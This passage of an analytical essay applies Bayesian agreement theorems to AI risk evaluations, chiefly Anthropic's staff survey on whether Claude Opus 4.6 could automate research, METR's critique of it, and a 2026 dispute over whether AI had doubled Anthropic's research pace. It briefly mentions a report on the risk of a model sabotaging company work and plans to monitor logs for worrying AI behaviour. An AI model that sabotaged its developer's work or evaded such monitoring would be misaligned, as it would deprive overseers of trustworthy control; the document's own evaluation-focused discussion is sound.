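A general limit on such stalemates comes from Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, who asked how long two people with a common prior must talk before they roughly agree. He counts them as agreeing once their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, where the shared prior supplies the probability. If they announce their current estimates in turn, they reach this point after at most

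1 / (δε²)

messages. To be within ten percentage points of each other with 90% probability, they need at most 1 / (0.1 × 0.01), or 1,000 messages. For 20 points and 80% the limit is 125. It is the same however much either person knows, which surprised Aaronson, who had set out to prove that agreement takes too much communication to be realistic.

The proof tracks the average square of the latest estimate, taken over the shared prior. Across all the states in which a speaker would announce a given number, the listener's replies average to that number, because the listener has taken the announcement into account. The average square of the replies is therefore higher than that of the announcements by exactly the average squared gap between the two. If the gap exceeds ε with probability at least δ, the message raises the average square by more than δε². An estimate between 0 and 1 cannot have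 an average square above 1, so there can be at most 1 / (δε²) such messages.

Under the bound, two people with a common prior have at most a 4% chance of staying more than 50 points apart through 100 messages. For a gap of 20 points, the bound rules nothing out until the two sides have exchanged more than 25 messages, and evaluators who have published a report, a response and a rejoinder have exchanged only three. The bound depends on how many times each side has read the other's latest probability, reconsidered and announced its own, not on how long the exchange took.

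The direction of the replies may reveal more than their number. Aaronson imagines Alice, who puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 90%, talking to Bob, who puts it at 5%. He argues that Alice should expect her announcement to bring Bob, on average, to 90%. This is too strong as a claim about what Alice expects. In the four-state example, person 1 can say "1/2" knowing that person 2 will stay at 1/3. The claim does hold for an onlooker who shares the prior and has heard only the conversation, which is all the proof of the bound requires.

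Such an onlooker should expect the next announcement to match the last one, on average. Rational disputants may even swap sides, as they would in the coin example if each had tossed only once but did not know that the other had. After the first exchange, the person at 2/3 would drop to about 0.48 and the person at 1/3 would rise to about 0.52. Aaronson says he has seen mathematicians swap sides like this at a blackboard, whereas political arguments usually produce grudging concessions at best. The same test could apply to evaluators who assess many models together. If an outside team announces its probability before the developer does, the developer's probabilities should average out to the outside team's. If they were consistently lower, it would be hard to believe that the two teams shared a prior and trusted each other's judgement.

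People can reach agreement through very crude messages, provided everyone knows exactly what the messages mean. In one version of Aaronson's procedure, each person says only whether their estimate is higher than, lower than or close to the estimate of an imaginary third person who shares the prior and has heard the conversation so far. The number of messages still grows in proportion to 1 / (δε²), although the constant in his proof is about 3,000 times larger.

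Announcing estimates in turn can be slower than other methods. Aaronson constructs a case in which it takes nearly 1/ε² messages, because every message that settles one disagreement creates another. A different procedure, in which both people add random noise to their messages, needs only two in the same case.

### Agreement that leaves evidence unshared

Two people can also agree immediately and learn nothing. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, each person sees a different one, and they want to know whether the coins match. Whatever each person sees, the other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so both announce a probability of 1/2. They would have announced this however the coins had landed, so the announcements carry no information, and repeating them would not help. If they told each other what they had seen, they would know the answer.

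This kind of agreement requires that neither person could know the answer alone. *Agreeing to agree* (2011) proves this for two firms that each know only their own finances. If it is common knowledge that both firms give an event the same probability, strictly between 0 and 1, then it is also common knowledge that neither knows whether the event is true.

It is less clear how often this happens. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a review of the 1982 paper on the forum LessWrong, replaces the coins with dice. With fair dice, two people who each see one die both give a match a probability of 1/6, so they learn nothing from each other's announcements and are stuck. But if the six faces have probabilities of 16.4%, 16.5%, 16.6%, 16.7%, 16.8% and 17.0%, anyone who announces their exact probability of a match also reveals what they rolled. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that stuck cases are rare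 in the sense that a tiny asymmetry is enough to break them. But this result depends on people announcing exact numbers. If the players round to the nearest whole percentage, they say "17%" after five of the six rolls and are nearly as stuck as before. Evaluators who give a probability at all are unlikely to give it to a tenth of a percentage point.

People who start with the same number may also have good reason to move away from it together. In another of the review's examples, a coin lands on one side 90% of the time, and each side is equally likely to be the favoured one. Someone tosses it twice. Two people each see one of the tosses, chosen at random, and neither knows whether the other saw the same one. If both see heads, both give a probability of 90% that the coin favours heads. Hearing the other say "90%" raises this to about 94%, because the probability would be 90% if they saw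 the same toss and about 99% if they saw different ones. Two evaluation teams that both report 90% are in the same position if neither says which tasks it used. Readers will become too confident if they assume that the tests were independent, and not confident enough if they assume that the tests overlapped completely.

The number the parties agree on can therefore be much less accurate than the one they would reach by sharing their evidence. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one question Aaronson's work leaves open is when the agreed estimate is also approximately correct.

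### Weaker demands on the agents

All of these results assume perfect reasoning from a known prior, which no evaluation team can manage. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a condition that people can check against their own record. In its example, a doctor and a machine-learning model take turns each day predicting a new patient's outcome until their predictions are within ε of each other, and then they learn the actual outcome.

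The condition is a form of calibration. For example, on the days when the model predicted 50% in the third round and the doctor predicted 30% in the fourth, the outcomes must average 30%, and the same must hold for every other pair of successive numbers. If both parties meet the condition over enough days, they agree within 1 / (δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days, as in Aaronson's theorem. Their final predictions on those days also have a lower squared error than either party's first predictions. Neither party needs a prior, and Collina and colleagues show how to convert any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition.

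They also let the two parties exchange recommended actions, such as which treatment to give, instead of probabilities. The parties agree when each considers the other's recommendation at most ε worse than their own. This takes at most 1 / (δε) rounds, or 100 when δ and ε are both 0.1. This version might appeal to evaluators, because a verdict is more like a recommended action than a probability. But both parties must judge the actions by the same measure of benefit, and two teams with different cut-offs for declaring a crossing don't share one.

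*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) gives a less encouraging result on exchanging actions. It examines what share of the possible reward people obtain when they tell each other only which action they expect to be best. They may have to exchange arbitrarily many bits even when the problem needs little communication. The value of what they agree on falls exponentially as problems need more communication.

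Evaluators have trouble using calibration mainly because, unlike the doctor, who finds out what happened to each patient, they rarely learn the outcome. A team that gives a 20% probability that a model could help a novice make a weapon will probably never find out whether it could, so it cannot build the record that the condition requires.

Other authors have kept ideal reasoning and dropped the common prior. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, proves that two agents with different priors can still reach approximate agreement on a single task, and that the exchange can lead them to a common prior with high probability however far apart they began. The number of messages is then of the order of

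D + 1 / (δ²ε²),

where D is the number of states. Aaronson's bound contains no such term. Just twenty independent yes-or-no questions about a model produce more than a million states, so once the priors differ, the guarantee is of little practical use.

Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, weaken the common prior assumption. They require only that two people would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. They show that, under two further conditions on how each person reasons, two people must have equal posteriors if each is certain of the other's posterior, certain that the other is certain, and so on.

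One of those further conditions deals with surprises. In their example, the possible states are a, b, c and d. Alice and Bob both start out certain of d, but the true state is b. Alice learns that the state is b or c, and Bob learns that it is a, b or c. Their shared prior gave a, b and c zero probability, so it doesn't determine how they should now divide belief among them. Alice becomes certain of b and Bob becomes certain of c. Alice's posterior for b is now 1 and Bob's is 0, and each is certain of the other's posterior, certain that the other is certain of theirs, and so on. Yang and Brandenburger exclude such cases by requiring that anything a person is certain of be part of their information. Two evaluators who started with the same view that an ability was impossible, and then saw signs of it, might disagree in much the same way.

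The assumption that people with the same information assign the same probabilities is still strong. Two teams that reach different probabilities from the same test log violate it as clearly as they violate the common prior assumption.

### Exchanges in the laboratory

McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and private information*, tested how well people make inferences of this kind. Participants began with private information and acted on it. The experimenters then announced a statistic summarising the whole group's actions, participants could revise their actions, and the process repeated. Perfect reasoners in this design would continue until they had common knowledge and had pooled all their information, without getting stuck as in the example of the two matching coins.

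The theory roughly predicted what the participants did, but they inferred less from the public statistic than perfect reasoners would have, and they pooled only part of their information. The experiment is not a direct test of two people trading posteriors, because participants saw a summary of the group's behaviour. The inference is similar, though, since in both cases people have to work out from an announcement what others must have seen. The experimenters also chose what private information to hand out, which nobody can do in forecasters' long debates about AI risk, for example.

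The LessWrong review suggests one reason why people fall short. Someone who hears that a friend's probability is now 70% has to work out which observations would have produced that number after everything said so far, and will often get stuck. Aumann suggested another reason in 1976, that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic biases in forming their posteriors. Both difficulties are easier to overcome when people can see the observations themselves. A team that learns only that another team has moved from 20% to 35% has to guess why, but with the test logs it could check the other team's reasoning and look for what its own tests had missed.

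## The survey of sixteen Anthropic staff about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the work of a junior researcher. It relied mainly on a survey of sixteen employees, and followed up with five of them about their answers before reporting that all sixteen agreed. Rational people who keep exchanging probabilities also end up agreeing, but these employees did not reach agreement that way.

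A model crosses the threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 stresses that this takes more than doing most of a junior researcher's short tasks, because the job also includes long projects.

Anthropic had built automated research tests that would have ruled the ability out if the model scored low, but Opus 4.6 did well on most of them. In one test, the model has to speed up a piece of low-level code, and Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up would take an expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its steps, and 427-fold with an experimental one. It scored 0.61 on a set of small research projects, just above the 0.6 threshold for ruling the ability out. Anthropic concluded that most of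 its tests were saturated, meaning that they could no longer show that a model lacked the ability.

Anthropic included people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance in the survey, because the heaviest users of the model might have work that is unusually easy to automate. The key question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to scaffolding and tooling. Eleven people chose "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Three thought replacement likely with those improvements, and two thought it already possible.

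Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the higher answers. Several had also given answers that were hard to reconcile with these, for example that the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It therefore summarised the result as 0 of 16. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, states that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It omits the five initial answers and rates the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

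In the system card, Anthropic was less confident. It described the model as in a "gray zone", with an unclear margin to the threshold, and thought it highly probable that models in the near future could cross it. It also published the report its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold, on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic already met the policy's other requirement, a security standard, so the verdict made little difference to what it did. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, responded "Yikes" to the use of a staff survey. He thought the company was right to release the model under its existing safeguards, but that its system for making such decisions had broken down.

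### METR's objections

METR began a formal review of the report's case on automated research in March 2026 and published it in May. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and other non-public material. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the wording of the survey and the answers it allowed. The title referred to "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for its next tier of safeguards, and the opening line told staff that their answers would be a main input on ruling it in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording could have steered staff towards understating the model's capabilities. It considered this and the small sample minor problems.

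METR gave more weight to the range of answers, since the lowest option covered everything from 0 to 50%. It also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, because its own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of surveys on the subject. Staff also had to estimate how much the model could do with better tooling, and some of them might not have used the model much. In the speed-up test, a new scaffold more than doubled the model's best result, which suggests how hard that is to estimate.

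METR also learned that one of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the key question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR concluded that the report had wrongly counted the missing answer as a "no". It thought an accurate summary would say that one person gave no direct answer and that the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

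METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report in two places, by noting the missing answer and by describing the scaffolding improvements as "modest", as the survey had. METR published its original review alongside a second one written for the corrected report, and recommended that people read the original. It promised to publish another review if the corrected report contained any other change that affected its opinion.

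### Why the five answers changed

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied exchanges in which two people state probabilities for the same event and either may revise theirs. The survey instead had staff choose from a short list of options, and Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied higher risk. Neither organisation mentions Anthropic giving these people a probability of its own.

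Some of the changes probably came from clarifying the event. For example, someone might have given a 70% chance when they thought the question was about most of a junior researcher's short tasks, then 20% on learning that it meant the whole job. Both answers could be right because they concern different events. The follow-up would then have made the answers meet the theorem's first premise, that the parties judge the same event, without changing anyone's opinion of the model. The inconsistent answers support this explanation, since someone who doubts that a model can manage week-long tasks with help has little reason to expect it to replace a person who does them alone.

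Anthropic's other explanation was that people had reconsidered their answers. In Aumann's model, reconsidering can't change a posterior, because a perfect reasoner has already drawn every conclusion from the evidence. Real people often improve an answer by reconsidering it, but Anthropic prompted only five of the sixteen to do so.

There is little sign that the changes came from new information, since neither organisation reports that the follow-ups told anyone anything new about the model. Someone who received a message from Anthropic might have inferred from the message itself that most colleagues had answered "unlikely", which would be a reason to become more doubtful. But the eleven who had answered "unlikely" would also have had reason to become less doubtful if they learned that five colleagues disagreed.

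Pressure is harder to rule out. METR pointed out that an employee may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic did not publish how many people gave each explanation, so outsiders can't tell how many of the changes corrected a misunderstanding.

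Even without any pressure, following up on only one side distorts the count. Suppose that in another survey of sixteen people, four really think replacement likely and twelve do not, but a quarter of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. Six people then answer "likely", three of them by mistake. If the organisers follow up with only those six, they correct the three mistakes and report three. The fourth person who thinks replacement likely is among the ten who answered "unlikely", whom nobody asks again. Following up with everyone would give the right number, four. In Anthropic's survey, anyone among the eleven who had judged a harder threshold than the official one would likewise have gone unnoticed.

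In April 2026, Anthropic reported a survey of eighteen staff about its next model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought that the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one with three months' work on scaffolding. Anthropic did not follow up with the respondents this time, though it suspected that "a clarifying dialogue" would lower these numbers, as it had for Claude Opus 4.6.

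An onlooker to a genuine exchange should expect no change in the answers on average, so Anthropic's ability to predict a fall needs explaining. Staff could tend to misread the question in one direction, Anthropic could have known something about the model that the staff did not, or the conversations could have pushed people towards lower answers.

More precise questions avoid some of this difficulty. Mowshowitz reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Anthropic later published an extended survey about Mythos that asked about different levels of ability separately. Staff gave the model a close to even chance on ambiguous week-long tasks and a somewhat higher chance on well-defined ones, but most did not expect a full replacement. Separate questions allow respondents to affirm an easier level without appearing to affirm a harder one.

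### How 2% and 49% become one verdict

Anthropic could truthfully have reported that none of the fifteen people who answered the key question about Opus 4.6 believed the model met the threshold, whether they had all put the chance of replacement at 2% or all put it at 49%. But to move from 2% to 49%, someone would need evidence about 47 times as probable if the model could become a replacement as if it could not.

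The single cut-off also makes some small changes of mind look large and hides some large ones. If someone's estimate drops from 55% to 45% during a follow-up, their answer changes from "yes" to "no". A drop from 45% to 5% is four times as large but doesn't change the count.

Unanimity does not make up for the missing numbers. Even if the fifteen shared a prior, and it were common knowledge that each put the probability below 50%, the sum used to prove Aumann's theorem would show only that the probability given their common knowledge was also below 50%, which does not support a rating of "very low".

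METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage. The extra option would identify those who thought replacement very unlikely, but only written percentages would distinguish someone who put the chance at 2% from someone who put it at 49%.

Anthropic may not have needed unanimity. It had set no cut-off for the survey in advance, though it expected that a model over the threshold would receive many "yes" answers from staff across most or all kinds of work. Five out of sixteen might not have counted as many, so Anthropic could have published the first answers and reached the same conclusion. It did much the same with Mythos, by which time the policy's threshold was the ability to replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic published the five higher answers and determined, mainly from its own daily use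 of the model, that Mythos did not meet that threshold.

### Agreeing on the risk but not on the evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in key fields, and that the risk of it causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But METR was uncertain whether the first claim was enough to establish the second. A model that wrote all the code and ran all the experiments, while people chose the direction, might speed up AI research enormously without automating all of it. (Anthropic and METR later disagreed about how much Anthropic's research had sped up.) METR also thought Anthropic was probably right to assume that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but wanted an explicit argument for this.

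METR's confidence came largely from evidence outside the report. METR had run its own tests of the model, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a risky field of science. Anthropic had also shown METR analyses of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes. These analyses and examples lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but not enough for METR to call it very low. METR wrote that if it had seen only the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

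An example with invented figures shows how two organisations can reach the same probability in this way. Suppose Anthropic and METR both start by giving a model a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability. Anthropic thinks the survey result is 20 times as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it, while METR thinks it is twice as likely. Both think months of uneventful public use are ten times as likely if the model lacks the ability.

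| | Anthropic | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the survey | 10% | 10% |
| After the survey | 0.6% | 5.3% |
| After months of public use | 0.06% | 0.6% |

Anthropic's probability when it publishes its report is 0.6%, the same as METR's when it publishes its review, but they hold it at different times and for different reasons. At any given time after the survey, METR's probability is about ten times Anthropic's.

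Both organisations in this example have seen the same survey result and the same public record, so private information does not cause the gap between them. They differ over how much the survey shows. In Aumann's model, that judgement is part of the prior, which covers both whether the AI model has the ability and what staff would say in either case. Two organisations can therefore both start at 10% and still have different priors. METR's review suggests a real difference of this kind. METR knew the survey questions and the first answers, and still thought the results showed little about the risk.

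METR's agreement therefore only weakly supports the judgement Anthropic made in February, before anyone had months of public use to draw on. Every new model raises the same problem, because its developer has to assess it before the public has used it. METR recommended tracking signs that might give earlier warning, such as how efficient the company's algorithms were becoming and how much it spent on AI research. Its agreement with Anthropic covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not Claude Mythos Preview. In the invented example, Anthropic would be at 0.6% and METR at 5.3% for a new model with the same survey result and no public record.

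## Anthropic and METR on whether AI research had doubled in pace

Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 against a threshold based on a junior researcher's job. Its policy of July 2026 instead requires it to judge whether AI could replace its whole research staff or has doubled the pace at which its models improve. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. METR, which had read a private version of the report, wrote in November that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by 15 July. The estimates behind these seemingly opposed statements were almost the same.

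### What counts as a doubling

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), models cross the threshold for automated research if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research. Anthropic and METR disagreed about this acceleration.

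To establish a doubling, Anthropic must "observe or expect" its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as both the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to research and the fastest rate it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than extra staff or computing power, for example. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

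Anthropic gives an example of the arithmetic. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before, and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these amount to a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Two normal years multiply to 81-fold, so the developer has doubled its pace if it achieves about 81-fold in a single year. Because the growth compounds, the acceleration is a ratio of logarithms:

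acceleration = log(scale-up in the latest year) / log(scale-up in a baseline year).

An 18-fold gain in a year is only about 1.3 times the normal pace of 9-fold (log 18 / log 9). Doubling the pace would take an 81-fold gain. If computing power kept growing at its normal rate, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year to reach that, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

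To double the pace of progress, AI would have to more than double researchers' effective labour, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that their effective labour would have to increase roughly four to nine times. Anthropic warns in the policy that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress.

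Whether the pace has doubled can depend on the baseline. Suppose a developer would have expected its models to gain 10 points a year on some index without AI's help, but their fastest past rate, sustained over three generations, was 12 points a year. If they now gain 21 points a year, they are improving 2.1 times as fast as expected but only 1.75 times as fast as their previous best. The developer has not crossed the doubling threshold, although someone who used only the expected rate would conclude that it had.

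Once Anthropic crosses the threshold, it plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. Its other plans include ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not commit to following them alone. When it updated its plans in April 2026, Anthropic noted that it had already launched the security projects, so some of this work did not depend on the verdict.

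### One report in two versions

The August report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Leading indicators are measures that move before the change appears in finished models. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speed-up in 2025, but thought that AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trends since.

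Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster but, in the company's view, not yet twice as fast. It also reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had become "less confident" that it had not reached the threshold.

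Anthropic was more exact in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read both versions and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought it plausible that Anthropic had by then crossed what METR called its "early warning threshold". These judgements are compatible because crossing the threshold obliges Anthropic to take precautions and does not mean that a catastrophe is likely. METR thought the public version had understated the acceleration, but Zinner reports that most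 of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

METR supported its criticism by calculating that the private report's figures for one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, meaning that the recent rate of improvement was 1.97 times the baseline rate. In Anthropic's own example of a 9-fold baseline, this would mean a scale-up of about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold for a full doubling. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

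The 1.97 comes from a single indicator, while the threshold concerns capabilities as a whole. The figure is neither METR's estimate of how much overall progress had accelerated nor its probability that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. With the indicator at 1.97, the overall acceleration could still be 1.6 or 2.3.

### How an estimate below 2 makes a doubling plausible

Suppose an organisation's best estimate of the acceleration is a factor of 1.95, and its uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4. The probability that the true figure exceeds 2 is then about 45%. The organisation can truthfully write "not yet by a factor of 2", because it thinks a doubling slightly less likely than not, and also that a doubling is plausible. Anthropic made the first statement publicly and the second in the private version.

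The probability depends on both the estimate and the uncertainty:

| Best estimate | Standard deviation | Probability that the true figure exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1.60 | 0.4 | 16% |
| 1.95 | 0.04 | 11% |
| 1.95 | 0.4 | 45% |
| 1.97 | 0.4 | 47% |
| 2.05 | 0.4 | 55% |

"Less than a factor of 2" fairly describes every row except the last, although the probabilities run from 4% to 47%. An organisation that estimates 1.95 can be nearly 90% sure that it has not doubled its pace only if the standard deviation of its estimate is about 0.04. It would have to know the pace of progress to within a few per cent, and nobody measures AI progress that precisely. In its separate assessment of Anthropic, which used data up to October, METR put the acceleration on one composite of benchmarks at about 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

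Two teams can also reach opposite conclusions from nearly equal estimates. If both report a doubling whenever they think it more likely than not, a team that estimates a speedup of 1.95 times will say no and a team that estimates 2.05 will say yes, even though the probabilities they assign to a doubling differ by only ten percentage points.

Anthropic's real probability of a doubling was probably below 45%. It thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so it must have put the chance of any higher figure, including anything above 2, below 50%. If it thought there was a 60% chance that 1.95 was too high, and the curve keeps its shape, the probability of a doubling falls to about 35%. The threshold also has other conditions. If Anthropic was 80% confident that these would hold if the pace had doubled, the probability of crossing the threshold drops to 28%, which could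 still reasonably be called plausible.

METR could have started from the same 28% and still written what it did, because it said only that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold. Calling something plausible expresses the speaker's own uncertainty, so it does not contradict someone else's judgement that the thing is probably false. The two organisations would then have had the same posterior and differed only in whether they reported the chance that the threshold had been crossed or the larger chance that it had not.

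The policy's wording is consistent with both. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" a doubling, but only has to find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause. If plausibility had been enough for the doubling too, Anthropic's sentence in the private version would have met that part of the definition.

### What METR had not seen

Hidden information is a weak explanation for the difference in wording. Brinsa reports that from 12 August to 29 October Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers who could explain them. This was more access than METR had expected.

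Anthropic could still decline individual requests from METR. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and had no chance to, so it could learn about staff's daily use of them only from records and interviews. Such daily use had been Anthropic's main evidence on Claude Mythos Preview.

If the missing evidence had made Anthropic more doubtful than METR, its researchers should have leaned towards "not crossed" more than METR's did, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned that way. The missing evidence could still have made one group more confident than the other, but neither organisation published the numbers needed to check.

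The timing of the evidence may matter more. Anthropic published its report in August, whereas METR could use data up to the end of October, so its judgement about July rested partly on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic wrote its report. Scores for later models can help show whether an earlier rise was a lasting change in pace or a single jump. Anthropic had the later evidence too by November, so the fairest comparison is between what the two sets of researchers thought in the autumn, and by then most of them agreed.

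Researchers probably had different priors, but these differences did not clearly separate the two organisations. METR notes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about what to make of it. Such differences of interpretation count as differences in priors. Since "most" researchers, not all, leaned towards no, colleagues who had the same documents may have differed with each other as much as METR differed with Anthropic. The theorem treats each party as one person with one posterior, but an organisation has a single posterior only if its members settle on a number.

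Premise 3, that the parties update by conditioning, is harder to check. In a 2 November amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic admitted that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A team that knows it tends to notice late should allow for having missed something again, and so assign a higher probability to a doubling. Anthropic still thought its July estimate was more likely too high than too low. This may have been reasonable, because leading indicators can rise without a matching improvement in finished models. But an outsider would need to see how Anthropic weighed these two points to know whether it had updated well.

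The two organisations also came close to satisfying premises 4 and 5, that each believes the other's reports and that the posteriors are common knowledge. METR had read Anthropic's private statement, and Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, so Anthropic had the chance to read the review before publication. Brinsa reports that after METR's report, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. However, the two organisations did not both state a probability. Judging from their words, both seem to have thought a crossing by 15 July plausible but less likely than not. This wording suggests overlapping ranges of probability, as the result of Pawlowitsch and colleagues requires, so none of the five premises need have failed.

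### What the public could infer

People who had only the public report, by contrast, did not know Anthropic's posterior. They knew that its estimate was below 2 and that its confidence had fallen by an unstated amount.

An example with invented figures shows how far the vague wording can leave a reader from Anthropic's own view. Suppose a reader knows that Anthropic's standard deviation is 0.4 and, before reading the report, thinks that any central estimate below 2 is equally likely to be 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 or 1.95. Anthropic would write "less than a factor of 2" in all five cases. These estimates imply probabilities of a doubling of 2%, 7%, 16%, 31% and 45%, so the reader should adopt the average, about 20%. If the reader decides that "significantly faster" rules out 1.2, the average rises to 25%. If Anthropic's estimate is in fact 1.95, its own probability is 45%, and the reader is 20 points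 too low despite believing the whole report and reasoning correctly.

Writing "roughly two" instead of "less than two" would have removed most of this gap. If Anthropic used "roughly two" only for estimates within 0.1 of 2, the reader would know that the probability of a doubling lay between about 40% and 60%. "Less than two" put estimates of 1.95 and 1.2 in the same cell of the reader's information partition, so METR's complaint about the wording was substantive.

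Readers could also have misunderstood which quantity had not doubled. The policy concerns the rate at which capabilities improve, but the news reports described research going faster. A reader who took this to mean that researchers were less than twice as productive would have thought the threshold was a long way off, because productivity has to rise several times over before capabilities improve twice as fast. That reader and Anthropic would have been judging different events, so premise 1 would have failed as well as premise 5.

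Confidentiality does not fully explain the vaguer wording. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's review, and METR still published the 1.97. By November, Anthropic evidently did not think that a figure so close to 2 had to stay secret, though it may have been more cautious in August, when the figure was newer.

METR's review moved the public much closer to Anthropic's real opinion, but not until November, almost four months after the date in question and shortly before Anthropic changed its verdict.

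### How Anthropic came to declare a crossing

Anthropic disclosed the change in its prospectus. In the original version of 26 October, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it disclosed that it now considered the threshold met. This determination rested on "what we expect from future models" and on how fast the company was progressing overall, not on observations of its current models. Zinner, who compared the three versions, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

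A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. As Zinner points out, the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go, so both statements can be true.

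Anthropic's November determination does not prove that Anthropic was wrong in August, or that METR was right to be more worried. METR assessed whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. In November Anthropic was judging a later date, with later evidence and forecasts of models still to come. Rational people can become steadily more confident that a company has doubled its pace if the pace keeps rising. A test for disagreement in Aumann's sense must use the same event throughout, and Anthropic did not revise its published view about July.

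Anthropic did not change the definition either, and on 2 December it still listed the July version as its current policy. But the determination relied on the word "expect", which makes the August verdict harder to interpret. A company whose central estimate is just below 2, and which thinks the pace is still increasing, would ordinarily expect to pass 2 before long. If expecting a doubling within the next few models is enough, Anthropic could arguably have declared a crossing in the summer. To say "not yet", it must have doubted that the pace would keep rising, given weight to its suspicion that the estimate was too high, or taken "expect" to require more confidence than it had. The policy doesn't say how probable the doubling must be or how soon it must come, so two careful readers with the same forecasts could disagree about whether those forecasts meet the definition.

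Including expectations makes practical sense because much of the evidence about acceleration, as Anthropic put it in the filing, "is derived from lagging indicators". A benchmark trend steepens only after researchers have built better models, so a company that waits for the trend before strengthening its safeguards will act after the research that made stronger ones necessary. Relying on forecasts avoids this delay but makes the verdict harder for outsiders to check. METR could examine an acceleration that had already appeared in Anthropic's data and publish a figure for it. Anthropic did not state in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not share them because of Anthropic's redactions. The public therefore had less information for judging the "yes" in November than METR had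 given it for judging the "not yet" in August.

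## How outsiders responded to METR's redacted assessment

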